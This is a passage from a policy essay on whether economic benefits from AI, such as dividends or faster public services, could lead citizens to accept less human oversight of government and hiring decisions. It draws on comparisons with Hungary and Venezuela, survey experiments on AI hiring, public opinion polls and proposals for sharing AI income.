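In Hungary and Venezuela, the leader who gained power also handed out the benefits. With AI there may be no such person. A company might sell a ministry a system that processes tax returns faster, without either of them thinking of the faster refunds as a bribe. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has to plan the loss of human influence, since each company and government department gains from adopting systems that work. Better services would then resemble economic growth more than patronage, because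 nobody would take away a person's refund if she complained about the system. A government dividend paid from AI revenue would be closer to what Orbán did, since the government would have power to protect.

People also give up something somewhat different when they lose human oversight. Most citizens never personally inspect how an office makes decisions, and they may care about oversight only when a decision goes against them. In this respect, oversight resembles the courts and auditors that people in conjoint experiments gave up more readily than elections. This suggests that a modest benefit might be enough for people to accept losing it.

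A loss of human oversight is probably harder to see than a conventional power grab. When Chávez's allies enlarged the Supreme Court, his opponents could point to a law and a date. An official who gradually stops questioning an AI system's recommendations leaves no comparable trace. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue as before, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters in Yeung's experiment punished violations they had seen one after another, but voters in that future might not see any violation to punish.

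The payments could stop, as in any rentier state, but people might find it harder to get back the oversight they had given up. Hungary's new government could return powers to judges in 2026 because the country still had courts and people trained to run them. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) points out that governments lose expertise as they replace staff with AI systems, which makes the change hard to reverse even if the systems perform badly or the public turns against them.

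The comparison is weakest in what a rival could offer. Orbán's extra pension didn't depend on a weak Constitutional Court, so a challenger could in principle promise voters both the pension and a strong court. But part of the benefit from AI may come from removing human reviewers, who are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that don't. If they are right, a candidate who promised to keep oversight would also have to promise voters slower services or smaller dividends.

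The trade-off between AI's benefits and human oversight depends on the kind of oversight. Paying someone to read every file could cancel most of the savings, but hearing appeals costs money only when somebody appeals. A rival could probably offer most of the same benefits while keeping a right of appeal.

### What people say they would accept

No country has yet paid its citizens a broad dividend from AI, so nobody has tested whether such a payment would make them tolerate less human oversight. The existing evidence comes from surveys and experiments in which the benefits are small, vague or hypothetical.

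Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied human control and the quality of the results separately. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what rejected applicants could do about it.

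| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
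| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Better results can win people over. A system that decided alone but wrongly rejected only 10 percent of qualified applicants would be about as popular as one that wrongly rejected 30 percent but left the decision to a human. If the more accurate system also took away the right to a review, most of the respondents' choices would probably favor the less accurate one.

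But better results didn't make people care less about human control. Applicants valued a right of review about equally at every error rate, which suggests they wanted it for more than correcting mistakes. Involving a human raised a system's chances by 28.5 points when it made few errors and 23.9 when it made many, though Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into that drop, which depends on the statistical method. Frederiksen found the same pattern with political candidates, whose competence didn't make people more tolerant of their breaking democratic rules.

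Every system in the experiment wrongly rejected at least 10 percent of qualified applicants, so people might still stop caring about human review if errors became very rare. The experiment's human reviews were also free and instant, unlike real ones.

People may be willing to use a system they object to. On a five-point scale, the job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8 percent doubted that it was legitimate and intended to apply anyway. A person who needs a job may put up with a system she thinks is wrong, much as a Hungarian villager might have put up with a mayor. An employer who looked only at the number of applications would not notice her objection.

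Wuttke and colleagues tested something closer to the idea that benefits can buy tolerance. In a survey experiment in Britain, people read about either human officials or AI systems handling tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. When the description emphasized efficiency, AI raised trust in government even though it lowered people's sense of control, a combination that would suit a government that wanted less oversight. But both trust and the sense of control fell sharply when people read that it was hard to understand the AI system, challenge its decisions or stop using it. Tolerance may therefore depend on whether people hear about these problems, which would again make control of the news valuable to a government.

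People are more relaxed about delegating their own errands. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent could do for them. Those who expected to save money were more willing to hand a task over. People were also more willing to delegate travel and communication than anything to do with their health, but many still wanted to stay involved or have the final say. The link with savings is a correlation. Also, someone who lets an agent book her flights risks only her own holiday, and she may feel differently about an agency that lets AI decide other people's bail.

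More contact with AI has not obviously made the public more accepting of it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared representative surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults from early 2022 and summer 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 percent, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent. The two surveys questioned different people, and much else changed between them, including a surge of news coverage, so we can't tell whether using AI changed anyone's mind. The data are also old for a fast-moving subject.

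American polls since then show strong support for regulating AI, even with trade-offs. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a poll, dated to September 2025 by Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 percent preferred speed. Majorities of both parties agreed with keeping the rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters in June 2026 chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation by 78 percent to 8. They also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems,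 by 66 percent to 21, so most weren't simply hostile to AI.

These results count against the idea that people will readily give up rules for progress, but they are weaker evidence about whether people would do so for money. Slower development doesn't take away anything respondents already have. A family that got a tenth of its income from an AI dividend might answer differently if it heard that stricter rules would shrink the dividend.

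Many Americans also don't expect to gain much from AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 17 percent expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42 percent a negative one. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier. In a CBS News poll (2026), a majority expected AI to take away jobs. People who expect to lose from AI have good reason to want it regulated, whether or not they value oversight for its own sake. If AI brought large benefits, some of this support for regulation could disappear.

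### Norway, competition and elections

Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, so established institutions might survive AI wealth too. Drago and Laine partly agree, and cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the usual political damage from oil. But they say few countries have institutions as good as Norway's.

A better reply uses their own figures, which show that Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, so most of the rest has to come from its people and their businesses. Norway's case therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall while it still needs its citizens to work, but not what happens when it no longer does.

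Perhaps no country will reach that point. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation can raise wages even while workers get a smaller share of national income. If an hour of work produces $100 of output and workers get 60 percent of it, they earn $60. If automation raises output to $120 and cuts their share to 55 percent, they earn $66. Autor and Kausik estimate that further automation would raise the average wage in the United States and in all 11 other industrialized countries they studied. People would then get much of the gain from AI as pay, so they would depend less on the government than if they got it as a dividend, and they could still strike.

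This is a serious objection to both arguments, as long as AI leaves people work to do. The estimates come from decades in which machines replaced some tasks and people moved to others. In Autor and Kausik's model, wages fall to zero if labour's share of income does. They also warn of political trouble if capital's share grows and workers own little capital.

Competition among AI suppliers could also protect people by letting them leave a company that offers no human review. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that a handful of firms dominate the market because frontier models cost so much to train. People may therefore have few alternatives. More competition might not help much, because it pushes companies to offer whatever customers will pay for, and customers may choose the cheaper service while hoping that somebody else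 pays for oversight. Competition also can't protect people from a government agency such as the tax office, because they can't switch to another one.

Voters can also keep a benefit and vote out the leader who provided it, as Hungarians did with Orbán's protection against high energy prices. The same could happen with an AI dividend if elections still decide who governs. But a new prime minister would inherit ministries that run on AI systems, and might have to keep those systems if the government lacked the staff to do the work itself.

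### Proposals for sharing the gains

Growiec and colleagues survey the main proposals for spreading the income from AI and judge them by their effect on inequality. They expect that if AI can do every essential task, nearly all income will eventually go to owners of physical capital such as computing hardware and robots. They therefore favour giving everyone either a share of that capital or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it.

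For the purchase argument, it matters more whether anyone can take the payment away.

| Proposal | What a citizen gets | Right or discretion | How she could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A regular payment | A right, once a law fixes who gets it and how much | Parliament cuts it or lets inflation erode it |
| Universal basic capital | Her own stake in capital such as computing hardware or robots | A property right | The state seizes the stake or taxes away the income |
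| Public wealth fund | A dividend, or public services that the fund pays for | Depends on the law behind the fund | The government spends the returns on something else |
| Token tax | Nothing directly | At the government's discretion, unless another law commits the revenue | The government spends the revenue on something else |

A basic income would be a programmatic transfer, so no official could stop one person's payment because she had joined a protest. Parliament could still cut everyone's payments at once. Universal basic capital offers more protection, since the income comes from something citizens own. If they could sell their stakes, though, many might do so when they needed cash, and a few buyers could end up with most of the capital.

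A right to a payment can also be weaker than it looks. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, using a formula in state law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needed the legislature's approval each year, like other spending.

Irwin and colleagues' proposed token tax is a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 a customer spent on using its model. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. But the tax would give governments more of the revenue that, according to the withholding argument, makes citizens less necessary. Kulveit and colleagues raise this problem about redistribution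 in general. If the state becomes the main distributor of AI wealth, citizens lose their economic leverage over the state, and it gains leverage over them.

The token tax would apply only to final users, not to AI that businesses sell to each other. This reduces the danger a little, because the government would still gain from having citizens with money to spend.

Even a secure payment would not give anyone a say over AI systems. A country could give every citizen a legal right to a payment and still let its agencies make decisions that nobody can challenge. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued the right to a human review separately from good results, and a legislature can also provide it separately. The European Union's data protection law gives people a qualified right to contest certain fully automated decisions and have a human intervene. New York City's law on automated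 hiring requires a bias audit and a notice on how to request an alternative process, but it doesn't require employers to provide that process.
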